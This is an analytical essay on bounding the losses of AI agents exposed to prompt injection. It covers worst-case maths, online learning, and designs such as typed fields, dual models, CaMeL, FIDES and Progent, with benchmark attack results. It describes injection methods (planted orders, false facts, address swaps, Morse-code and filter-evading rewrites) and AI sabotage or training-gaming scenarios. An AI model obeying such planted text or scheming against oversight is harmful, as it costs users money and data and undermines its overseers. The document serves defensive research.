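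Computer scientists developed smoothed analysis, which studies adversaries with this handicap, to explain why some algorithms, such as the simplex method for linear programming, are fast in practice even though contrived inputs make them extremely slow. In the original version, an adversary picks any input and nature then disturbs it slightly, for example through measurement error. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, use a newer version, in which the adversary can make no input more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. They prove that T inputs from such an adversary, even one who reacts to everything the algorithm has done, almost always lie within a uniform random sample of roughly T/σ inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This means the adversary can't rely on an input too rare to turn up in the larger sample.

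The agent reads a product page exactly as the seller wrote it. Wording that had almost no chance of appearing in testing can therefore become billions of times more likely, which makes B too large for the bound to be useful.

If the operator applies the cap to kinds of page instead of individual pages, as an operational profile does, the bound holds only if the failure rate within each kind stays the same as in the test. Reviews, for example, might never make up more than twice the share of the agent's reading that they did in the test, but a dishonest reviewer would still change how often the agent fails when it reads them.

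The cap holds when the designer's own software does the reweighting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the better-looking part of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best-looking action. If 1 in 10,000 trusted purchases is bad, and the agent picks at random from the top tenth, it makes a bad purchase at most once in 1,000 tasks on average. This holds even if a hostile page changes which purchases look good, as long as it doesn't change the trusted distribution. The weak point, according to *Embedded Agency*, is where a trusted distribution would come from.

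### A cap on the attackers' share

An operator who doesn't know the attack success rate can assume the worst, which is that every hostile page causes the largest possible loss. If hostile pages reach a share ε of tasks, then

expected loss ≤ (1 − ε) × A + ε × [largest loss]

At ε = 1%, the bound is 0.99 × $0.06 + 0.01 × $200, or about $2.06 per task, no matter how skilled the attackers are.

The same arithmetic gives the same figure for an operator with a 1% doubt about whether the test was representative, but the risks differ. That operator will probably lose six cents or less per task, with a small chance of losing $200 on every task. An operator with hostile pages in 1% of tasks could lose $200 on one task in 100, month after month.

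Attackers might also choose which tasks to hit, picking those that would otherwise have gone well and skipping those the agent would have gotten wrong anyway. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) derives a bound of this kind, and for the shopping agent it adds less than a tenth of a cent.

The bound is much lower if attackers can only promote existing pages, not write new ones. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the worst case for this mixture, in which most inputs follow the tested distribution and a share ε follows a reweighted version of it. Suppose merchants can use advertising to make existing pages up to 100 times more likely to appear in 1% of tasks. Those tasks lose at most $6 each on average, and the overall bound is about $0.12. Nearly all of the $2.06 therefore comes from the attackers' ability to write new pages.

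The bound holds only if something keeps ε at 1%, and nothing does on the open web. The keyword search of Common Crawl implied planted instructions in roughly one task in 10,000, which would give a bound of $0.08, but that count reflects what attackers chose to do in October 2025. An operator can keep ε at or below 1% by letting the agent read unvetted sources in at most 1% of tasks, provided the vetted sources are free of attacks. To limit losses to attackers to six cents per task, the operator would have to restrict unvetted sources to about one task in 3,300. An email agent can't use this approach without ignoring most of its mail, because strangers decide how often they write.

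An average over all customers also gives little protection to any one of them. In a million tasks, ε = 1% allows 10,000 hits, and an attacker with a grudge could aim them at every task that one person runs, making ε 100% for that person.

### A cap on the number of messages

Suppose a seller can influence only a product's rating, v, which runs from 0.1 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. The seller then has N = 50 possible messages. Everything else the agent reads is the ordinary context of the task, c, and comes from the operator's own records. The seller may see the whole context, know the agent perfectly and choose the most damaging rating each time.

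Losses are never negative, so the largest of the 50 losses in a given context is no more than their sum:

largest L(c, v) over v ≤ sum of L(c, v) over all v = N × [average of L(c, v) over all v]

Averaging both sides over ordinary contexts gives

average loss against the worst rating ≤ N × [average loss with a uniformly random rating]

The operator can measure the right-hand side by drawing ordinary tasks, replacing the rating in each with one of the 50 at random, and running the agent. If 10,000 such tests are clean, the average loss with a random rating is at most $0.06, so the loss against the worst rating is at most 50 × $0.06 = $3 per task. A million clean tests lower the worst-case bound to $0.03. The test design in effect enforces a reweighting cap, because every rating has a 1-in-50 chance in every context and no attacker can make one more than 50 times as likely.

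The factor of 50 is sometimes exact. If a single rating fools the agent in 1.5% of contexts, and no rating fools it in the rest, a random rating succeeds in 0.03% of tests, but a seller who knows the right one succeeds 1.5% of the time. Trying all 50 ratings in every context wouldn't save any work, because the operator needs 500,000 clean runs to lower the bound to $0.06 per task, whether they cover 10,000 contexts with every rating or 500,000 contexts with one random rating each.

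A short list of messages can still include lies. A seller who buys fake reviews can send a rating of 5.0, and the agent may sensibly choose the worse shoe. The operator has to count that purchase as a failure in the test. The test may then show failures, in which case the calculation starts from a higher average.

The number of possible messages also grows quickly when attackers control several parts of the input. If the agent compares a dozen products and an attacker can set the rating of any one of them, there are 12 × 50 = 600 possible messages. Testing with a random product and a random rating then gives a bound of $36 per task after 10,000 clean runs, or $0.36 after a million. If the attacker controls all twelve ratings, there are 50^12 possible messages (about 2 × 10^20), too many for any feasible number of tests to give a useful bound.

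With 10,000 clean tests, the calculation gives a bound below the card limit only if there are fewer than about 3,300 possible messages. Three lowercase letters allow 17,576, and even a million tests aren't enough for four letters. A page of 300 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 allows 10^1200. The method is therefore useful only for agents designed to reduce untrusted content to a few fixed choices before it can affect a decision.

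### A correction after every mistake

Online learning, in which a system learns while it works, offers guarantees that don't depend on any input distribution. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) presents a simple method called the halving algorithm. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is right. For the shopping agent, each rule might classify every possible purchase as acceptable or not. For each input, the learner follows the majority of the rules still on its list, finds out the correct answer, and removes every rule that got it wrong.

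When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so the list shrinks by at least half. The right rule always stays on it. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

log₂ [number of candidate rules]

With 1,000 rules, the agent makes at most nine mistakes and loses at most $1,800 in total, even if it runs for a century and attackers write every page. With a million rules, it makes at most 19 mistakes.

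The guarantee limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. As Littlestone points out, an adversary could repeat one example any number of times before moving on to examples the learner can't yet handle. An agent that completes 10,000 ordinary tasks without a failure may still make all nine mistakes later.

The list also has to contain a rule that is always right, which sometimes doesn't exist. If an email says the department head approved a refund, and the agent can't check, the same words may be true from one sender and false from another. In such cases, researchers bound the learner's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule on the list. If the best rule fails on 1% of the attacks, an agent with low regret still fails on about 1% of them.

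A long list weakens the bound. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Online Learning*, notes that the halving algorithm can learn any rule that fits in a program of fewer than b bits while making at most b mistakes. For a program of one kilobyte, that allows about 8,000 mistakes, or $1.6 million. The algorithm would also have to consult up to 2^8,000 rules before each decision, which no computer can do.

If the list of possible rules is infinite, there may be no bound on the agent's mistakes. Suppose the right rule is to reject any price below a threshold the agent doesn't know. An adversary can offer a price in the middle of the range still in doubt, declare the agent's answer wrong, and repeat this with the half that remains, so the agent is wrong every time. Rounding prices to whole cents prevents this, because there are only about 10,000 thresholds between $0 and $100, and the agent can find the right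 one with at most 13 mistakes. But *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) describes the families of rules that have a finite bound against unrestricted adversaries as "somewhat contrived."

A reweighting cap does much more for a system that keeps learning than for one that doesn't. If B is the cap, T the number of tasks and d a measure of how rich the family of rules is, Haghtalab and colleagues show that regret grows roughly as

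√(T × d × ln B)

For price thresholds, d is 1. Raising B from 10 to 1,000 multiplies this bound by only about 1.7, compared with 100 for a fixed agent's bound. Blanchard and Kpotufe extend the idea to other restrictions on the adversary. Roughly, learning works if the adversary can't keep finding inputs that are likely to appear and on which the remaining rules disagree. For large neural networks, however, d is typically in the billions, so the formula gives no useful limit until the agent has completed more than d tasks.

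### Two arguments that rely on correction

Christiano's low-stakes argument applies this idea to AI systems that developers keep retraining. *Low stakes alignment* compares each decision with what an aligned system would have done, assuming that every later decision is aligned. The total shortfall is then the sum of the shortfalls from each decision. If the training problem is convex, meaning roughly that training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, standard results show that the sum stays within the ρk√T limit. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects a similar limit to hold, partly because any workable alignment method must already make the aligned system about as easy to find as an unaligned one.

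Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) develop a fuller argument from the same basis in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to an offline data center, where the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and returns a paper. The developers then reset the data center.

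The developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a simulated human judge rewards the winner. If this works, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases. During deployment, debate evaluates every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it every k steps to stop the error rate from drifting upward. Writing e for the error rate that remains after training, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound on the total shortfall of the order of

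ρk√T + ρeT

The first term is Christiano's limit, and the second adds ρe per decision, however long the system runs. With ρ = $200 and e = 0.03%, the second term adds six cents per task.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and argue that serious sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run. Suppose, for illustration, that a run contains 1,000 actions, that 0.1% of actions are bad, and that sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in 9 million contains ten or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and made ten errors in the tenth would have the same error rate. Resetting the data center is meant to prevent runs from coordinating in this way, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

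They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. A major gap is that nobody knows how to show that a model hasn't avoided certain strategies in training to keep developers from reinforcing them. The argument also isn't designed to hold in high-stakes settings, where a few errors are enough to cause disaster. For those settings, they suggest training on candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out.

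The offline data center also keeps out text written by strangers, so the safety case doesn't have to address attackers who write the agent's inputs. A shopping agent lacks this protection, so attackers can make its errors coincide by publishing the same page on many sites, and they can try to keep the operator from noticing.

### Failures that nobody reports

The halving algorithm needs feedback on every mistake. Researchers use the name "apple tasting" for learning problems in which some mistakes go unreported. A learner decides whether to taste each apple or throw it away, and never finds out whether the apples it threw away were good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets no correction when it hides a genuine email that the user never looks for. For the shopping agent, tasting corresponds to sending a purchase to a person for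 a full check. If the agent lets a purchase through and the attack leaves no visible trace, nobody finds out that the agent made a mistake.

Suppose exactly one page is hostile, and it could be any of infinitely many. If the agent is told about every mistake, it makes only one, because it can trust every page until one fools it and then avoid that page. If it is never told, the seller can fool it with the same page every day. The operator can address this by checking a random share s of purchases. Over T tasks, the agent makes about sT unnecessary checks, and the page succeeds about 1/s times before a check catches it. Counting both as mistakes, the total is sT + 1/s, which is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. Over a million tasks, that is about 2,000 mistakes instead of one, half of them unnecessary checks and half successful thefts. Raman and colleagues prove that in this situation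 mistakes must grow at least in proportion to √T, whatever method is used.

The number stays bounded if the list of suspects is finite, since the operator can check each one once. This is useful for a list of 1,000 sellers but not for every page someone could write. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses which item from a known set to judge next. An operator reviewing an archive of old pages can choose in this way, but an agent can't choose which new pages it encounters.

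When the harm is purely financial, hidden failures may be affordable. If a check costs $1 and a theft costs $200, the best plan is to check about 1.4% of purchases. Over a million tasks, that costs about $14,000 in checks and another $14,000 in thefts, or under three cents per task. With 100 hostile pages instead of one, the total rises to about 28 cents per task. These figures assume that checks never miss an attack, so the checker has to read the full log of the agent's actions, not just its final reply, which often doesn't show the harm.

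### Many agents before one update

A correction also takes time to reach every copy of an agent. If one email reaches a thousand inboxes before the operator can update the agents, each of the nine mistakes can happen a thousand times, and the bound rises from $1,800 to $1.8 million.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay does much more harm when an adversary chooses the problems. If the problems arrive at random, delay only adds a fixed amount to the regret, since the learner eventually catches up. Against an adversary, it multiplies the regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each answer still outstanding, so each copy learns from only a fraction of the experience. If regret without delay is ρ√T, and up to k decisions are waiting for feedback, regret with delay is about

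k × ρ√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

Suppose the agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and the operator updates them daily. After a year, this formula gives about $10 per task, ignoring constant factors. If failures were random, the delay would cost at most one day's losses, $20 million, or about 55 cents per task over the year. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports the same pattern for problems in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The extra loss from delay keeps growing with the number of decisions when an adversary sets the losses, but not when they are random.

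Attackers can lengthen the delay. Joulani and colleagues' theorem assumes that delays don't depend on the learner's choices. If the agent asks about a suspicious purchase, the user can answer within minutes, but if it doesn't ask, a theft may go unnoticed until the card statement arrives.

### When only the largest loss has a limit

If nothing caps reweighting, the attackers' messages are free text, and corrections come late or never, the operator still has the card limit. Suppose T tasks include E exposures, with at most one exposure per task. Then

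total loss ≤ (T − E) × A + E × [largest loss per exposure]

For a million tasks with 10,000 exposures, the bound is $59,400 for ordinary tasks plus $2 million for the exposed ones. The tested failure rate affects only the $59,400.

Running more clean tests or analyzing their results more cleverly cannot lower the $2 million bound. An agent that behaves perfectly on ordinary pages but fails on every hostile one would pass any number of clean tests, then lose $200 at each exposure. The bound on losses to attackers is therefore the $200 loss limit times the number of exposures, regardless of the tested failure rate.

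Bounded-harm reasoning still works if the operator can tolerate a loss at every exposure to attackers' content, not just the loss from a single failure. The operator originally budgeted $60,000 for ordinary failures over a million tasks. To hold attackers' takings to the same amount, it could allow 300 exposures at $200 each or 10,000 at $6 each. The limit must cover all the losses that follow from an exposure. If a hostile page leaves a note that spoils the current purchase and the next nine, a $200 limit per purchase allows a loss of $2,000 per exposure.

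If the operator can't limit the number of exposures either, every task might include one. If the agent keeps no memory between tasks, the guaranteed limit on harm for a million tasks is $200 million, whether the failure rate in the clean test was 0.03% or 3%.

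## Which input restrictions restore a bound?

The $200 million limit assumes that any hostile page can make the agent do anything its card allows. An input restriction weakens that assumption by enforcing limits on which content, or which form of content, can reach the part of the agent that decides. Some restrictions reduce the number of exposures, and others reduce what an attacker can do with each one.

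In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with the current kind of language model, but they think an agent built for one job can if its designers give up some of its abilities.

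### Approved sources

The operator can limit the agent to a list of sources. If strangers can't write to any of those sources, there are no exposures, and the 6-cent bound holds again for an agent tested on the same sources.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer's chatbot that comes close to this. It looks up answers in the company's own documents, and if one contained an injection, the company could probably find out which employee was responsible. But they assume the documents include no product reviews.

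Approving sources does not stop attacks through customer reviews, because a website the operator approves can still carry text written by an attacker. A large retailer may deserve trust for its prices and delivery dates, but it also lets anyone with an account add text to the same page.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that handles this case. FIDES, the system they built at Microsoft, can record who might have written each piece of data. When two pieces are combined, the result is labeled with the possible writers of both. If the retailer wrote a listing and a stranger wrote one review, the label on the combined page means that the stranger might have written any part of it. To keep the price usable, the software has to label the price and the reviews separately.

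For email, the equivalent of an approved site is an authenticated sender. Mail servers can check a sender's address with the DMARC standard, and an agent could accept password-reset links only from addresses the user trusts. But passing the check does not show that the message is safe. An attacker can pass it from their own domain or from a colleague's stolen account, and an honest colleague can forward a hostile message. The software also has to take the sender from the mail server's record, because a language model can treat text in the body as a second email from someone else.

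Labels can be wrong when they are first assigned. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to assign labels. Most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting. The deployed version of FIDES also treats unlabeled data as trusted.

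Restricting an agent to approved sources also deprives it of information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a coding agent restricted to trusted documentation and code would be much less useful. For example, a shopping agent that can't read reviews won't learn that a shoe runs a size small.

### Typed fields

An agent can use pages written by strangers if only certain types of value reach the model that chooses its actions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) allows whole numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a predefined list, but no free text. One model reads the page and fills in the fields, and a second model uses them to decide what to do. An injection can still fool the first model, but it can only make that model fill in wrong values.

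Suppose the deciding model sees only the price, rating and stock status of twelve pairs of shoes. A seller can't tell it that the user has already approved the deluxe pair, because there is no field for that claim. The seller also can't leave instructions in the agent's memory, as long as the memory holds only the same fields. If a hostile note would otherwise have spoiled this purchase and the next nine, the possible loss per exposure falls from $2,000 to $200.

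The seller can still lie about the price. If the cheapest honest pair costs $80, the seller can list a pair at $60 and charge $180 at checkout. Hidden text on the page could also make the reading model report $60 when the page shows $180. The deciding model picks the best values it sees, so the loss can still come close to the card limit.

The restriction helps more if ordinary code can now make the choice. Suppose the code buys the cheapest pair in stock with a rating of at least 4. To win the sale, a dishonest seller has to quote less than $80. If the payment software also refuses to pay more than the quoted price, the user loses less than $80 even if the shoes never arrive. With hostile pages in 1% of tasks, attacks then cost at most $0.80 per task on average, instead of $2.00. The operator can establish this limit without testing any attacks, and it holds even for tricks nobody has thought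 of yet.

The argument fails if a seller can change a rival's record. If one model reads all twelve pages together, a hostile page could make it report every other pair as out of stock, letting the seller quote the full $200. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore give each document to a separate reader and then combine the results. In their product-review example, each reader checks one review against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use." A malicious review can still make its reader tick every category, but an ordinary fake review that praises everything can do the same.

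If a language model still makes the choice, the operator has to test how it reacts to unusual values, and the number of possible messages matters again. Prices in whole cents up to $200, 50 ratings and two stock states allow about 2 million messages per product. Using 20 price bands and five ratings instead reduces that to 200, or 2,400 in total if the attacker controls any one of the twelve products. A million clean tests on random messages would then bound the average loss at $1.44 per task.

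The fields need size limits too. A long list of whole numbers can spell out a sentence in character codes, and the attacker in the Grok case got an instruction through in Morse code. In a coding example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues let the agent see outside code only as a formal description, with method names of up to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive these restrictions, but a name that short can still contain an instruction, such as "delete_all_files_now".

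Typed fields exclude any information the designer didn't provide a field for. For example, a shopper with wide feet needs information that may appear only in reviews, and the agent can't use it unless someone has created a field for width. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the categories before it reads any reviews.

### Plans made before reading

An agent can also choose its steps from the user's request alone, before it opens anything a stranger wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans to read today's calendar and email it to John's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still make the email say whatever the attacker wants.

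The plan fixes which tools the agent uses, but the agent can settle some details only after it has read something. A shopping plan might be to search, compare and buy one item. A hostile page couldn't make the agent buy ten items or email anyone, but it could influence which item the agent buys. The protection is weaker when a tool can do many things. If the plan allows the agent to find and move files, an injection could get it to find private files and move them to a public drive.

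The AgentDojo benchmark includes a defense that relies on a similar commitment. Before starting, the model switches off every tool it predicts it won't need. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. An attack can still succeed if the remaining tools are enough to carry it out.

An agent with a fixed plan can't change its steps in response to what it learns. If a database query returns data that doesn't answer the user's question, the agent can't try another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this limitation to matter little for an email and calendar assistant, because the order of its steps should rarely depend on what strangers have written.

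### A reader without tools

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the pattern, a privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the software stores the address under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then instruct the software to send a message to VAR1 without receiving the address itself.

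A model can't follow instructions in text it never reads, however persuasive the text is. The pattern also handles material that won't fit into typed fields, because whole paragraphs can pass from one tool to another without that model reading them. For example, an agent can have the quarantined model summarize three emails and then post the summary in a chat channel.

An attacker who wrote one of those emails can blank the summary or fill it with false statements. The summary can also carry a new injection to its next reader, possibly a colleague's agent. If the quarantined model has access to private data while it drafts a reply to the attacker, an injection can make it hide some of that data in the draft.

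Attackers can also change where an agent sends data. Willison gives the example of asking an assistant to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting." A privileged model can correctly plan to look up the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, and send the file. But if an attacker has edited the notes to include a different address, this plan sends the file to the attacker. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this as the gap that isolation leaves open, since an attacker may still manipulate the data passed to a correctly chosen tool.

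### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes much of this gap. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and stores every value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their records, and allows or denies the call. For the request about Bob, the policy could require the address to come from the user's contacts, so it would block an address taken from the notes. It could also stop the agent from sending Bob a confidential file that he has no permission to read.

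FIDES makes similar checks, but the agent works step by step instead of writing a whole program first. When a tool returns data less trusted than anything already in the model's context, the software stores the data in a variable instead of showing it to the model. The model can pass the variable on or query a quarantined model about its contents. It can also read the variable, but the software treats everything it does afterward as influenced by untrusted content.

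Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an important action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The second allows data to go only to people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dana may read another, only Bob and Carl may receive a text that draws on both. An operator can relax the first policy for narrow answers. For example, the policy might let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, because such an answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence.

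The software enforces these rules whatever the model outputs, so they guarantee where data can go even in the worst case. But FIDES tracks only data that moves directly from one place to another, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from those calls. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this indirect kind in their own system.

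Narisetty and colleagues also report CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Its models read and wrote almost three times as much text in total.

FIDES also stopped every benchmark attack that broke its policies. The table shows Costa and colleagues' May 2025 results for the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o and no attacker present. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

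| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. That is the right comparison for an operator who has already decided to enforce those policies, but for one who is still deciding, enforcing them with FIDES would lower task completion by 34 percentage points.

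Much of that loss came from the model. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its lead over an ordinary agent under the same policies grew to 16 points. Newer models would probably lose less, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

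### Why a filter is not a restriction

A filter is a classifier that removes or blocks suspected injections before they reach the deciding model. It does not reliably restrict the input, because it judges a text by its wording, which the attacker chooses.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the drafts a seller might write. A seller who tries 300 independent drafts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If stock status is a yes-or-no field, the seller can send only "yes" or "no," however many drafts they write.

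A filter is usually a trained model, so attackers can fool it too. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the detector Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of attacks in another set, and every attack when the attacker added only separator characters.

In a similar experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite attacks for up to three rounds to get past a detector that sees only the item carrying the planted text. Rewriting reduced the share of attacks the detector caught from 98.9% to 74.3% for planted orders, and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false statements about the current situation. The rewritten attacks did no better overall than the originals against DRIFT, a published defense with its own filter, but the model had not rewritten them to beat DRIFT.

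Filters are still worth having because they lower the attack success rate, but using a filter to decide what counts as trusted is dangerous. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted once a classifier has cleared it, and they warn against weakening the guarantees this way. An attacker who fools the classifier would then get past every rule that relies on the label.

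### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that the published results for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come mostly from fixed attack sets. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked strong against fixed sets. To see whether enforcement outside the model holds up better, Narisetty's team attacked a system called Progent.

In Progent, a language model writes rules about which tool calls a task needs, and ordinary software blocks all other calls. This limits the agent's actions more than its inputs. But the language model can update the rules as the agent reads, so untrusted text can influence them. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that tries to get the rule-writing model to allow a malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that someone has already authorized.

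The new attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, while AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 4.2% with Progent and 25.8% without it. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording, meant to fool the rule-writing model, also made the agent itself less likely to follow the injection. With Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks while under the standard attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

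This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with eight user tasks in each of three areas. In office work, no attack succeeded even without a defense, so the evidence that the defense helps comes only from banking and Slack. The attackers used only one template. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of enforcement, but they say they haven't shown that Progent can withstand a serious attacker. They suggest next testing an attack that uses only actions the rules allow.

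### Which forms of influence get through

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, from November 2026, consists almost entirely of attacks of that kind. The attacker tries to change an amount, a recipient or a message in the task the agent already has. For each of 90 cases, Zhang and colleagues wrote texts that pursue the same harmful outcome in up to six ways. In the disputed refund, for example, the buyer might order the agent to pay $1,074.99, threaten a chargeback if the refund is smaller, or claim that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance.

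The table shows the attack success rate for each form of influence, averaged over five models. The last row gives the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| What the planted text does | No defense | DRIFT's filter | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an order | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| Invents a rule | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 1.4% |
| Predicts a false consequence | 13.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% | 1.1% |
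| Misstates what the agent can do | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.0% | 1.5% |
| Misinterprets a figure | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
| States a false fact | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% | 1.3% |
| Tasks completed without attack | 95.3% | 98.0% | 74.9% | 13.3% |

The filter removes most instructions but misses many false facts, which read like ordinary information. Progent barely helps, because the task requires paying a refund and only the amount is wrong. An agent running on GLM-5 made 64 tool calls that would have carried out an attack, and Progent blocked five of them.

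CaMeL keeps the success rate of all six forms of attack between 1.0% and 1.5% because it checks where a value came from, regardless of how the text justifies it. In this test, it required amounts, recipients and similar values to come from trusted fields. But the agents then completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, and 5.8% in the marketplace cases.

Agents that complete few tasks also tend to carry out few attacks, so this comparison counts successful attacks per 100 completed tasks. Under attack, the count was about 20 for undefended agents, 9 for agents with CaMeL, and 7 for agents with DRIFT's filter. By this measure the filter did slightly better than CaMeL, although attackers who adapted to it could change that.

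The 13.3% is hard to reconcile with the 77% that CaMeL's developers reported. The two tests used different tasks and models, and Zhang and colleagues adapted CaMeL to their own setup, including its policies and trust labels. They caution that their results may not hold for the original systems, and they didn't test FIDES. Their tasks are also harder for this kind of design, because the agent has to get many of the important values from records it looks up along the way.

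They suggest that a defense should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. In the refund case, the amount could come only from the platform's order record. The buyer's evidence could still inform the decision whether to pay a refund.

### Tasks that need the text

Restrictions work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do, and badly when the untrusted text has to, as when a user says "Do what this email asks."

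Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on what the agent reads. The steps depend on it in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of these, as its designers intended.

Similar requests can differ in whether untrusted text has to determine the agent's actions. In 2023, Willison wanted an assistant that could "update my TODO list with action items from that latest email from Julia." The dual-model pattern can do this because the software can copy the items into the list without the privileged model reading them. But if the user then asks the agent to complete the tasks due today, a request that Costa and colleagues discuss, the items have to determine what the agent does. Anyone whose words ended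 up in Julia's email may have written those items.

Designers can recover some of these tasks by deciding in advance what the text may ask for. FIDES can check a user's emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model answers yes or no and, if yes, extracts the date, time and participants for the calendar tool. An attacker can put a false meeting on the calendar but can't make the agent do anything else. The quarantined model could also choose from a short menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, but each action that makes the agent more useful also gives the attacker another option.

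Sometimes an agent can complete a task using only trusted data. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged the transactions by their amounts, which were trusted, and never opened the subject lines, which strangers could write. Because GPT-4o's decision depended only on trusted data, FIDES let it change the password.

Restricting an agent's actions doesn't help when the user wants the text itself. Someone who asks what reviewers think of a shoe will get a summary of the reviews, including the fake ones. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from its goals.

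Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem in the field to be tasks in which an agent's action has to depend on untrusted text. Current systems mostly handle these tasks by asking the user to approve the action. Nobody has a general account of which of them an agent can do safely, so designers have to work out for each task which parts of the action must depend on the text. To pay an emailed invoice, for example, an agent needs the amount from the email, but it can take the account number from the user's saved payees. A forged invoice could then overstate the amount, but it couldn't direct the payment to a new account.

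## Which limits on actions help when inputs stay open?

An operator who can't restrict what an agent reads can still restrict what it does. The designer then assumes that some attacks will succeed and asks how much damage a deceived agent can do.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker to argue for limits on the agent's actions. The worker can give out refunds and gift cards, and some customers lie to get them. The employer sets rules for the worker but expects a few liars to succeed, so software caps how much the worker can refund each customer. OpenAI recommends asking which controls should apply to a human in the agent's position, then building them.

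OpenAI's reason is that the most effective attacks now look more like confidence tricks than commands. In 2025, outside researchers reported one example, an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It asks for an employee's name and address to be sent to a "compliance validation system" and says the assistant has full authorization to send them. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. To stop it, a filter would have to detect a lie about a company with little information about that company.

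### Ways in and ways out

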